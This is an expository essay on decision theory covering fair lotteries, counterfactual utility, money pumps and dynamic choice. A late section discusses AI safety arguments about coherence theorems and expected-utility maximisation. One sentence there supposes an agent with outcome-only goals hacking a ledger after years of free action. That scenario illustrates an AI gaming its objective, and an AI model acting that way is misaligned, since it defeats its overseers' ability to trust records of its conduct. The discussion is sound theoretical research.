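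The case of Maurice showed that any pattern of real choices can satisfy transitivity if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like. Only non-practical preferences can then violate it. Broome uses this point against followers of Hume in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines a reply by Dreier.

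Dreier tries to use non-practical preferences. Maurice chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. Dreier would ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and the option of staying at home having turned down Rome. No real choice offers that pair. If Maurice would rather stay at home in the imagined choice, Dreier counts his circle of choices as rational, because Maurice cares which alternative he turned down.

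Mamou objects that this test can fail people whose choices are reasonable and pass people for the wrong reason. Mauricette makes the same three choices because she loves skiing and loves Rome, but gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but they don't suggest that she prefers any kind of staying at home to mountaineering. Alanis has the same reasons as Mauricette, but she also happens to be someone who would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. She passes the test, although this preference does not explain her circle of choices. Dreier could ask about every imaginary pair, but then people would have to make a great many odd comparisons before they could count as rational.

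Requiring non-practical preferences seems harmless when both alternatives are possible. Someone who reads about two hospitals can sensibly think it better that Ann won a fair toss in one than that a surgeon picked her in the other. The hospital's real choices can even show how much it values the toss. Suppose tossing delays the operation and may spoil the kidney. Let a wasted kidney have utility 0, one given outright 1, and one given after a toss 1 + f. If expected utility represents the hospital's preferences, and it would toss at a 4% risk of spoiling the kidney but not at 6%, then

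0.96(1 + f) > 1 and 0.94(1 + f) < 1

so f is between about 0.04 and 0.06.

Requiring preferences about impossible alternatives is harder to defend. An administrator asked to rank the constant act in the table has no basis for an answer, and if she makes one up, the utilities that Savage's theory assigns to outcomes will partly depend on what she made up. Savage's proof needs impossible acts, but the calculation about the spoiled kidney did not use any. Since a hospital can value a fair toss without them, it makes sense to look for a theory that does not require them.

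### Ranking propositions instead of acts

Richard Jeffrey developed such a theory, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In it, an agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each proposition has a probability, P, and a desirability, Des, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

Des(X or Y) = [P(X) Des(X) + P(Y) Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

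Suppose a swimmer thinks she has a 10% chance of getting cramp if she swims. If swimming without cramp has desirability 10 and swimming with cramp has desirability −20, then swimming has desirability 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The desirability of swimming with cramp is also an average, since she might or might not drown, so no proposition has to be a final outcome.

Besides a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, Bolker assumes two axioms about preferences. Averaging requires that when X and Y cannot both be true, "X or Y" ranks between them, or ties with them if they tie. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. The agent combines each with the same third proposition, which is better or worse than they are, and checks whether the combinations tie. The axiom requires the test to have the same result whichever third proposition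 she uses.

Broome explains that averaging is much weaker than independence because the agent never has to mix prospects in arbitrary proportions. Propositions keep the probabilities she actually gives them, so she does not have to imagine a coin controlling the weather. She also does not have to rank a fair toss in which nobody tosses anything, because this proposition cannot be true and Jeffrey's theory does not rank impossible propositions.

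The hospital's preference now causes no difficulty. If T is the proposition that a fair toss decides who gets the kidney, then

Des(T) = ½ Des(T and Ann gets it) + ½ Des(T and Bob gets it)

The theory doesn't require "T and Ann gets it" to be exactly as desirable as "Ann gets it outright", so T can be better than either outright gift. Averaging still holds, because T is no better than the better of its two possible outcomes.

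Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, do not think Jeffrey's theory is a good basis for decision theory in general. One reason is that it cannot rank propositions with probability zero. A hospital that is certain it will never toss a coin therefore cannot rank tossing one, even if it never does so because it thinks tossing is wrong. Another problem is that preferences do not usually determine a unique set of probabilities, so one cannot always separate an agent's beliefs from her desires. James Joyce solves this by adding a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, but many decision theorists want to derive beliefs from preferences alone. Mongin and Baccelli also object that using propositions for acts, states and outcomes alike blurs distinctions that a theory of decision needs.

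Broome defends Jeffrey's theory more narrowly, as an account of how good things are, which is what matters in comparing a fair toss with an outright gift. Under the theory, an act can be desirable because it would be good news, even if it does nothing to bring about the good thing. Critics object that decisions should depend on what acts cause. Broome allows that they may be right about decisions, but he thinks their objections do not affect the theory as an account of goodness.

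### What would have happened on tails

Calling one outcome "fair" and another "unfair" fits the hospital's preference but doesn't explain it. Bradley and Stefánsson want the theory to show what about the toss makes the outcome better. They think Bob had a chance because he would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way, so they extend Jeffrey's theory with propositions about what would have happened.

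Jeffrey's propositions are sets of possible worlds. Bradley and Stefánsson use sets of lists instead. Each list contains the actual world and, for each supposition, the world that would have been actual if the supposition had been true. They can then describe two cases in which the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney:

- (heads and Bob; Ann if tails). Ann would have received the kidney if the coin had landed tails.
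- (heads and Bob; Bob if tails). Bob would have received it anyway.

Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, and can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. The hospital prefers a case in which the other patient would have received the kidney had the coin landed differently to one in which the same patient would have received it either way, even though the coin lands the same way and the same patient dies in both. Suppose the first kind of case has desirability 1 and the second has desirability 0. If the coin lands heads, Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails. If it lands tails, Ann gets it, but Bob would have got it on heads. Both results have desirability 1, so the desirability of the toss is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Giving the kidney to either patient outright has desirability 0, because that patient would have received it however the coin landed.

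The same approach works for Allais's choices. A gambler may find winning nothing worse if another choice would have guaranteed her a prize. Broome would add fairness to the hospital's outcomes and regret to the gambler's, while Bradley and Stefánsson explain both preferences in terms of what could have happened.

Their solution gives up separability, a standard principle that appears in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as the independence axiom and in Savage's as the sure-thing principle. Under separability, the value of what happens if the coin lands heads does not depend on what would happen if it landed tails. The economist Paul Samuelson defended the principle by arguing that if heads comes up, tails cannot, so there is no reason to let the tails prize affect how we compare the heads prizes. Peter Hammond instead derived independence from assumptions about sequences of choices.

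According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Samuelson's argument actually supports ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. Someone can reject actualism and still satisfy separability. Suppose a relative of Bob's is glad whenever Bob would have received the kidney on tails, even if the coin landed heads, and she is equally glad whoever wins on heads. She cares about something that did not happen, but the value she gives to the prize on one side of the coin does not depend on the prize on the other. The hospital rejects both principles because it wants the patient who wins on heads to be different from the one who would have won on tails.

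Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, in their framework, maximizing expected utility requires separability, actualism and some strange beliefs. Expected utility, as they define it, requires your beliefs about what is the case to be independent of your beliefs about what would have been the case. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and you open one and find it empty. You can be sure you would have won by opening the other, but the independence requirement excludes this inference. They conclude that rationality does not require people to maximize expected utility.

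A defender of expected utility can reply that the formula applies to outcomes described in any amount of detail. If the description of the actual world includes everything that matters, such as whether the losing patient had a chance, then perhaps only the actual world matters. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that even with full descriptions, the formula requires what would happen on heads to be independent of what would happen on tails, in both probability and desirability. In the hospital case, Broome includes the lost chance in Bob's actual outcome, and then needs impossible acts if he uses Savage's theory. Bradley and Stefánsson keep the lost chance separate from the outcome and give up separability, but their theory explains why the toss must be fair to have any value.

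### Disliking the gamble itself

Some people care about risk itself, regardless of fairness or regret. The economist Jacob Marschak described a climber who prefers a route with a 95% chance of survival to one with an 80% chance, but who also prefers it to a completely safe route because he enjoys danger. Marschak thought this irrational. Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, thinks it makes sense if the climber ranks results and ways of climbing separately. The safe route is best for results because he wants to survive, but he also likes some risk in the way he climbs.

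Le Menestrel argues that gambling cannot be a feature of the outcomes in an expected utility calculation. He uses the choices in Allais's paradox as his example. If "€1 million, having gambled" were an outcome, the usual algebra would turn a comparison between two gambles into one where an option is "€1 million, having gambled" for certain. Nobody can gamble on a certainty, so the objection to a fair toss that Ann is certain to win applies here too.

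His model therefore ranks three things: processes, consequences (probability distributions over prizes), and behaviours, each of which combines a process with the consequence it leads to. All three rankings are complete and transitive, but expected utility applies only to consequences. An optimality axiom connects the rankings by requiring that if one behaviour's process and consequence are each at least as good as another's, the behaviour must be at least as good too.

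Now suppose that nothing has utility 0, €1 million has utility 0.9 and €5 million has utility 1.

| Choice | Option | Expected utility of the consequence | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% chance of €5 million | 0.100 | Gambling |
| First | 11% chance of €1 million | 0.099 | Gambling |
| Second | 10% chance of €5 million, 89% of €1 million, 1% of nothing | 0.901 | Gambling |
| Second | €1 million for sure | 0.900 | Not gambling |

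Both options in the first choice involve gambling, so the process cannot affect the decision. A person who chooses the chance of €5 million therefore prefers its consequence. By independence, she must also prefer the consequence of the gamble in the second choice, where the difference in expected utility is again 0.001. If she nevertheless takes the sure million, she must prefer not gambling. If she liked gambling at least as much as not gambling, the gamble would be at least as good in both consequence and process, and so, by the optimality axiom, at least as good overall.

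The explanation does more than redescribe her behaviour, because her choices could refute it. If the sure amount rises above €1 million, she must still refuse the gamble. If €3 million replaces €1 million throughout and she prefers an 11% chance of €3 million to a 10% chance of €5 million, she must also prefer €3 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of €5 million, an 89% chance of €3 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

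If a hospital is indifferent between giving a kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob, then by independence it must also be indifferent between the consequences of tossing a coin for the kidney and those of giving it directly to either patient. If it still prefers to toss the coin, it must prefer tossing as a process.

The model has trouble with very small risks, though. Suppose the sure million came with a one-in-a-million chance of nothing. Both options in the second choice would then be gambles, so the person would have to take the one with the better consequence, which is still the chance of €5 million. Such a tiny risk seems unlikely to change many people's minds. One could distinguish slight gambling from serious gambling, but Le Menestrel's example has only two processes. The model also assumes a fixed ranking of processes, which excludes someone who enjoys gambling for pennies but hates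 gambling for millions.

Other theorists keep a single ranking and describe the prizes in Allais's choices more fully. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) test this strategy by developing it with existing theories of regret and disappointment. They find that the result can preserve the axiom that Allais's choices threaten or reproduce those choices, but not both. Schwarz still prefers to keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function, though he concedes that this may be less convenient for some purposes. Le Menestrel also keeps the rule, but without a single utility function for everything his agent cares about.

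### Counting what another decision would have brought

Statisticians have recently faced a similar problem in medicine. A doctor who tries to do no harm may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved. She therefore cares what would have happened if she had decided differently. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows how expected utility can represent such preferences.

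Koch and colleagues define an outcome as a list (d; y₀, …, yₖ₋₁; x) of the decision d, the results y₀, …, yₖ₋₁ that the k available decisions would each have, and background facts x about the person affected. They apply the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to an agent who ranks all probability distributions over these lists. Her preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms if and only if some utility function on the lists represents them by its expected value.

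Koch and colleagues add two axioms, each of which limits how the agent may care about what did not happen:

- Irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. For the same decision and background facts, two distributions are equally good if the actual result is equally likely to take each value. Preferences that satisfy this and the first four axioms have an ordinary utility function, which ignores what other decisions would have brought.
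- Irrelevance of counterfactual correlation. For the same decision and background facts, two distributions are equally good if the result of each possible decision, taken separately, has the same probabilities. Together with the first four axioms, this makes utility a sum of terms, one for the result of each possible decision.

The second axiom addresses the practical criticism that nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under both treatments. A trial can show how many patients survive with each treatment, but usually not how many would survive with one and die with the other. If utility is a sum of separate terms, the survival rates are enough. But when there are only two possible decisions, such a utility ranks policies within a given population just as some ordinary utility would. The doctor can then evaluate her policies from the trial alone, but only by giving up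 the special weight she puts on causing harm. With three or more possible decisions, such a utility can sometimes rank policies in a way that no ordinary utility would.

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object to counterfactual utilities with a choice between two games of Russian roulette, which carry a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death. If saving a life by choosing the safer game counts half as much as saving one by choosing the more dangerous game, and the results of the two games are independent, expected counterfactual utility is higher for the more dangerous game. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between bail and release. Of every 42 people, 7 would be rearrested if released and 6 if given bail. If the two results are independent, bail prevents 6 rearrests and causes 5. A judge who gives half as much weight to the rearrests she prevents as to those she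 causes compares 3 with 5 and releases everyone. Her reasoning has the same structure as the roulette case, but it is at least defensible.

The theory also accommodates another version of Allais's choices, in which most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Koch and colleagues use a formula in which utility is the money won plus a term for rejoicing or regret:

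y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′))

Here y is the prize from the chosen option and y′ the prize the other option would have given. If λ is 0.003 and the options are independent, the sure $3,000 scores about 2,985 and the 80% chance of $4,000 about 1,580. In the other choice, the 20% chance of $4,000 scores about −820 and the 25% chance of $3,000 about −23,664. In this theory, regret explains the pattern, whereas Le Menestrel would infer a dislike of gambling. Adding a tiny risk to the sure prize would distinguish the two explanations, because it would hardly change the scores in this theory but would turn the sure prize into a gamble in Le Menestrel's.

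Critics also object that counterfactual utilities can produce circular preferences. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: a pays 2, 4 or 9, b pays 1, 6 or 8, and c pays 3, 5 or 7. If an agent only wants her prize to be higher than the one she turned down, and the lotteries are independent, she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, because the chosen lottery pays more five times out of nine. Koch and colleagues reply that "a when b was the alternative" and "a when c was the alternative" are different items in her ranking, which is transitive. Their reply is correct, but it protects transitivity in the same way that distinguishing between Maurice's two ways of staying at home does.

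The theory also requires non-practical preferences. For example, a doctor has to rank the policy of giving the drug to exactly the patients it would save, although she can never know who they are. Such policies are at least logically possible, unlike the constant act with the kidney. To determine a unique utility function, the theory also requires comparisons between different populations. If a doctor compares policies for only one population, her preferences don't determine how much better it is to treat one kind of patient than another.

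Koch and colleagues can represent a preference for not causing harm, a wish to avoid regret, and the disutility of a decision itself, but fair chances are harder to represent. If the only decisions are to give the kidney to Ann or to Bob, tossing a coin between them has the average value of those two decisions, so it can't be better than both. The hospital can treat "toss for it" as a third decision and give it extra utility. But the other results in the list are what would have happened under other decisions, such as giving the kidney to Bob, not what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. The extra value of the toss therefore comes from the decision's label, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson derive it from the other patient's chance of winning.

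This theory also leaves out motives. One doctor may withhold an untested drug because she is worried about her patient, and another because her employer pays her a bonus for keeping costs down. If their decisions, the patients' possible results and the background facts about the patients are the same, the theory treats the two cases as identical.

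## Whether sequences of choices penalize caring about process

A hospital that prefers tossing a fair coin for a kidney to giving it outright to either patient violates the independence axiom if outcomes record only who gets the kidney. The usual objection to violating the axioms is that, over a series of choices, the agent will end up with a result she ranks below one she could have had, which makes her incoherent in the third sense. If caring about process leads to such losses, people have a reason to stop caring about it, whatever their tastes.

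### Selling a traveller her own ticket

A traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and she will pay $10 to swap a ticket for one she prefers. She has a ticket to Amsterdam and $100. In what philosophers call a money pump, a dealer swaps her ticket for one to Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, then Cardiff for Amsterdam, charging $10 each time. She now has her original ticket and $70. After ten swaps she has no money and a ticket to Bangkok, which she could have had for the first $10.

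The pump works only if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that three offers are coming and that the dealer will leave as soon as she refuses one. At the third offer she would swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, so accepting the second would leave her in Amsterdam with $70. She would rather stop in Bangkok with $90, so she takes the first swap and refuses the second. Defenders of the axioms have therefore looked for "forcing" pumps, in which an agent's preferences lead her into a loss even when she knows every offer in advance.

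### Where the runner stops trading

The spectator expects to make money easily from the runner with the juxtaposed order, who would rather lose than cheat. He records only results, so she seems to him to prefer winning to losing and also losing to winning.

Suppose the spectator can predict how each race would go. She has a place on a doping team that would win. She can exchange it for a place in a clean race that she would lose, or in one that she would win. Each exchange costs $10.

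| Offer | What she would exchange | What he writes down | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A win by cheating for a fair loss | A win for a loss | Accepts |
| Second | A fair loss for a fair win | A loss for a win | Accepts |
| Third | A fair win for a fair loss | A win for a loss | Refuses |

He expects her to accept the third offer because in his notes it is the same as the first. But the first exchange moved her up her ranking, while the third would move her down, since she has spent $20 and already has what she wants most. Her ranking has only four places, so nobody can sell her more than three exchanges in a row, and each one she buys is worth the price to her.

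People who care about which other options they could have chosen are easier to exploit. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could go. Suppose he has a ticket to Rome and pays a dealer $10 to cancel it. He now has his favorite outcome, staying home after turning down only Rome. The dealer then offers him a mountaineering trip for $10. If he refuses, he gets his least favorite outcome, staying home after turning down the mountains, so he pays. He pays another $10 to swap the mountains for Rome, and is back where he started with $30 less.

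Maurice's ranking of the four outcomes is transitive, yet he could have kept both the ticket and the money. He loses because each new offer can turn staying at home into a different outcome. If he knew that all three offers were coming, he would keep his ticket. The runner avoids this kind of loss even without foresight, because no offer can make a fair win dishonest.

### Choosing by what is still reachable

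Peter Hammond's argument for the axioms does not need a dealer. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, represents decisions as trees. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others chance decides with known probabilities, and every branch ends in a consequence. A rule of behaviour specifies at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every tree. Hammond imposes three conditions:

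1. Unrestricted domain. The rule covers every logically possible finite tree.
2. Consistency. The acceptable options at any point are the same as they would be if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole tree.
3. Consequentialism. If two trees make the same consequences available, with the same probabilities, then acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.

The second and third conditions together imply that a choice depends only on the consequences the agent can still reach. They also ensure that an agent who has planned what to do at a later point still prefers to do it when she gets there, a property called dynamic consistency.

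The three conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking. Consider a tree in which a traveller first either takes Amsterdam or moves on to a second point, where she chooses between Bangkok and Cardiff. By consequentialism, she ends up with something she would accept if offered all three at once. By consistency, she chooses at the second point as if Bangkok and Cardiff had been her only options from the start. So if Bangkok is acceptable among the three, it is also acceptable when Cardiff is the only alternative. If Cardiff is acceptable in that pair too, then it is also acceptable among the three. The same holds for any other pair, because one can rearrange the tree.

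Suppose that Amsterdam is acceptable against Bangkok, and Bangkok against Cardiff. When all three cities are available, at least one must be acceptable. If Cardiff is acceptable, so is Bangkok, and if Bangkok is acceptable, so is Amsterdam. Amsterdam is therefore acceptable among the three, which makes it acceptable against Cardiff alone, so pairwise acceptability is transitive.

Completeness is easier to derive, since the rule must accept at least one option from every pair. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, discusses Hammond's original 1988 paper and accepts a reader's objection to this step. Someone whose rule accepts both options may find them equally good, or may be unable to compare them and pick arbitrarily. The theorem therefore shows that the person's behaviour fits a complete ranking, but not that the person has one.

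Independence follows from comparing two trees. In the first, with probability α the agent gets to choose between lotteries p and q, and otherwise she gets lottery r. In the second, she chooses at the outset between the mixtures αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. Both trees make the same two mixtures available, so by consequentialism she must choose the same one in each. By consistency, her choice in the first tree is the one she would make between p and q alone. She therefore prefers the mixture containing p exactly when she prefers p to q. Hammond then derives expected utility by adding a continuity condition.

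### What Allais's choices can cost

The cost of violating independence can be measured in dollars. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, considers people who make Allais's choices. Suppose such a gambler would keep each of her preferences even if every prize of the option she prefers were $1 lower. A fair coin decides which of two choices she faces.

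| Coin | She takes | She turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1 million for sure, less $1 | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing, less $1 either way | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |

Before the toss, the two options she will turn down together give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The two she will take give the same chances, but with $1 less in every outcome. So she follows her preferences at each choice point, yet ends up with a plan she would reject if she compared the two plans at the start.

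Gustafsson's argument assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another still prefers it after a small enough deduction, that a rational agent never follows a plan when she prefers another available one, and that better prizes with the same probabilities make a better prospect. It also assumes that rational preferences never force anyone to violate these requirements. Even a risk-averse agent can accept the assumption about prizes, because the two plans are equally risky.

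The plans match only if prizes are all the gambler cares about. If she thinks a million without gambling is better than a million won in a gamble, then what she gets on heads differs from everything in the other plan by more than the missing dollar. She may still be making a mistake, but losing the dollar no longer proves that she is.

### A promise made last week

Suppose that on Saturday Clara can help her neighbour move house or go to the seaside. The neighbour has plenty of other helpers and will not mind either way. Clara helps if she promised to last week, and otherwise goes to the seaside. She has the same two options on Saturday morning whether or not she promised, so if the consequences are just who carries the boxes and who swims, Hammond's conditions require her to make the same choice in both cases. Clara violates these conditions, though she does not seem confused.

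Hammond includes the past in the consequences. If an earlier resolution matters ethically, a full description of the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent honoured it. "Seaside, having broken a promise" and "seaside, having made none" are then different consequences, and Clara may rank them differently. Hammond admits that this can turn consequentialism into a tautology, with no content until someone specifies what counts as a consequence. He would rather people argued about which consequences should count than about consequentialism itself.

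This reply is hard to reconcile with the unrestricted domain, which allows any consequence at the end of any branch. Some trees will then have "seaside, having broken a promise" at the end of a branch on which Clara never promised anything. Deriving the ranking also requires her to choose between breaking a promise and never having made one, on a Saturday when only one of these is possible. The fair toss that Ann is certain to win raises the same problem. One could allow only trees that somebody might face, but this may exclude trees that the proofs need.

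Another reply is that Clara should follow her plan because she adopted it. Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice and contrasts it with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will want later and avoids situations where she would abandon her plan. In *Connections* (2012), a chapter of his book on dynamic choice, McClennen presents resolute choice as a pragmatically defensible way for agents who do not maximize expected utility to be dynamically consistent. The gambler in Gustafsson's tree could adopt the better plan before the toss and stick to it.

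The drawback is that if the coin lands heads, she has to turn down a sure $999,999 and take a gamble she likes less. She has learned only that the coin landed heads, which her plan already allowed for. Anyone defending the plan has to explain why it should outweigh what she now prefers, and "it was the best plan when I made it" will not persuade everyone. Clara's case is easier if she cares about keeping her word, because she then wants to help on Saturday. But then she values having kept a promise, so Hammond's reply applies again.

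Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, instead denied that past risks are irrelevant. On this view, an agent's preferences over her remaining options may depend on risks she has already borne, even if they did not materialize. Suppose the coin has given the kidney to Bob. If only the options still available count, the hospital faces the same choice as before, between giving Bob the kidney outright and tossing a coin. It prefers to toss, so it tosses again, and keeps tossing until the kidney spoils. If past risks count, Ann has already had her chance, and the hospital can give Bob the kidney.

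Machina's reply fits fairness well, but it makes decisions harder to hand over to someone else. A surgeon who comes on duty after the toss needs to know that there was a toss as well as which options remain. The reply also doesn't specify how far back to look. If Ann lost a draw for a hospital bed last year, it is unclear whether this year's decision should take that into account.

### Agents with gaps in their rankings

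Hammond and Gustafsson are concerned with what rationality requires, but some AI safety researchers have used similar arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They say that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. They also say that advanced AI systems will not follow such strategies, and conclude that these systems will maximize expected utility. Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the first claim.

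The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey give the conditions under which expected utility can represent an agent's preferences. None of them is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects undominated policies to expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

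That leaves room for agents with incomplete preferences, such as the owner of the Fabergé egg. Her rule is never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make her act against a preference only if it forbade B, for being worse than A, when C was even worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent who could foresee this would have kept A.

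Her rule violates Hammond's consistency condition because what she may choose now depends on what she has turned down. In a 2022 book on money pumps, Gustafsson defends completeness with a similar premise, that the rational status of an option does not depend on parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach. People who reject this premise to defend Clara's rule can hardly use it against the owner of the egg. Thornley adds that predictions about AI need a factual version of the premise, that advanced systems will ignore those parts of the tree. He also says that a system could easily avoid losses by taking them into account.

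One objection from readers was that decision theory is about behaviour, and an agent that sticks to its past choices looks from outside as if it has complete preferences. Thornley answered that an agent that has chosen A over B must avoid anything worse than B, but may still have no preference between A and B. Its behaviour might look complete after a wide enough variety of choices, but that could take a very long time or never happen. He also argued that anyone predicting behaviour has to specify what the agent's preferences are about, since paying to trade ice creams in a circle is a dominated strategy for an agent that cares about flavours, but not for one that cares about sequences of trades.

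Another reader found a counterexample to the rule. Suppose an agent turns down X for a better lottery Y, and Y turns out badly. Someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X, which is still much better than what it has. The rule forbids the trade, which seems absurd. Thornley accepted the objection and limited the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

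The assumption that agents know their future offers is more open to doubt. Thornley later became less confident that it is a reasonable assumption for predicting what advanced AI systems will do, although he pointed out that complete preferences don't protect an ill-informed agent either. Remembering every rejected option also takes resources that an agent might use better elsewhere.

Yudkowsky objected that the issue is whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function can represent it. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent yet undominated, and suggested that otherwise one might as well point to a rock, which has no preferences to violate. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. The egg's owner is not indifferent, so the owner's preferences can't be made complete this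 way.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Offered only A or C, she sometimes takes C. But suppose taking C brings two more offers, to swap C for B for a penny and then B for A for another penny. She foresees that she would end up with A and two pennies less, so she is willing to pay a penny to take A at once and avoid having the extra options. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never ends up with something worse by her own ranking than she could have had. An agent can therefore meet the third condition and still behave oddly, which makes the condition a rather weak test.

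### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a coherence theorem without trades or adversaries. At each time step, the current state and the agent's action alone determine the next state. The agent sees the whole state, and only the final state has value. Some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these are exactly the policies whose choices conflict, directly or through a chain of other states, between every pair of final states.

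The simplest example is an agent that always stays where it is, although it could move to any state at any time. When it stays in Amsterdam, Amsterdam must be at least as valuable as anywhere else. But it would also stay in Bangkok or Cardiff, so all three must be equally valuable.

The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest available value. Suppose the policy chooses s over t in one state and t over s in another. Then s and t must have the same value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If such equalities link all the final states, they must all have the same value.

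The theorem is nontrivial only because it restricts rewards to final states. If the agent may also get rewards along the way, then every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, for the same reason that every policy maximizes utility under the all-histories construction. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think of coherence as a property of agents that optimize "at a distance", by choosing now for the sake of much later results.

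Suppose the only final states are "medal" and "no medal". The runner takes the medal when she can win a clean race and goes without when she would have to dope. By the theorem, her policy is optimal only if she is indifferent between the two states. She does want medals, so her objective must depend on more than final states. The theorem implies that she cares about process, but it doesn't imply that she is worse off for it.

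In the discussion of the theorem, a reader imagined an agent that goes to prize room A if it enters by the front door and to room B if it enters by the side door. This behaviour cannot be optimal unless the two prizes are equally good. But it can be optimal if the final state also records how the agent got there and going straight ahead earns 3 extra points. When states record the path taken, different paths never lead to the same state, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and the theorem does not rule out any behaviour.

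Steve Byrnes used a ledger to separate two ways of caring about history. An agent that only wants the ledger to show certain entries in 2050 can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody can alter the ledger, a preference about its contents is really a preference about what happens along the way. A runner who wants the federation's files to show a clean record has an outcome objective and might dope if she could edit the files, but editing them would do nothing for a runner who wants to have run clean.

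### Pressure without a destination

Losses from conflicting preferences may affect how agents develop, even if an argument about those losses proves nothing about where agents will end up. Grace describes three ways this could happen: an agent may fix its own conflicting preferences, its makers may fix them, or it may lose out to more consistent competitors. The pressure comes from conflicts inside the agent, so it does not depend on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour.

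Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function fits this sequence, but if the assistant just wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, because it is paying an extra dollar a week for classes that its owner cannot attend.

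Grace expects agents that reform in this way to end up much as they started, only less conflicted. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. But a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because its preferences do not conflict. If that is right, the runner faces no such pressure either. Competition might still change her, since runners willing to dope could win more races and attract more sponsors, unless the federation tests everyone and bans those who dope.

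Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. As Grace points out, humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

### What counts as a loss

To show that someone has lost by her own ranking, a critic has to compare what she ended up with to what she could have had, and describe both in the terms that matter to her. The runner cares about the result, the process and the money. She paid $20 to turn a win by cheating into a fair win, and she would do it again. She also loses nothing by her own ranking when she gives up a medal to avoid doping, even though the spectator would have preferred the medal.

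The runner could still lose money for nothing. Suppose she pays $10 to leave the doping team for the clean race she would lose, and then $10 to rejoin. She is again set to win by cheating but has $20 less, and her ranking of the four pairs gives her no reason to prefer this to staying on the team and keeping the money. To deny that she is worse off, she would have to add that she values leaving and coming back. If she may add such values after the fact, no sequence of trades can count against her. A fair test therefore requires her to commit beforehand to which differences matter, which she does by ranking the four pairs.

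Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates his argument in terms of regret and gives an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to pay $2,228.41 for one with a radio, because the difference seems small. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio. Hammond uses "regret" to mean regret for an error the buyer could have foreseen, not disappointment at bad luck. Paying extra for the car with the radio would be such an error if the man cares only about cars, radios and money, but a buyer who hates haggling twice might reasonably prefer to buy both at once.

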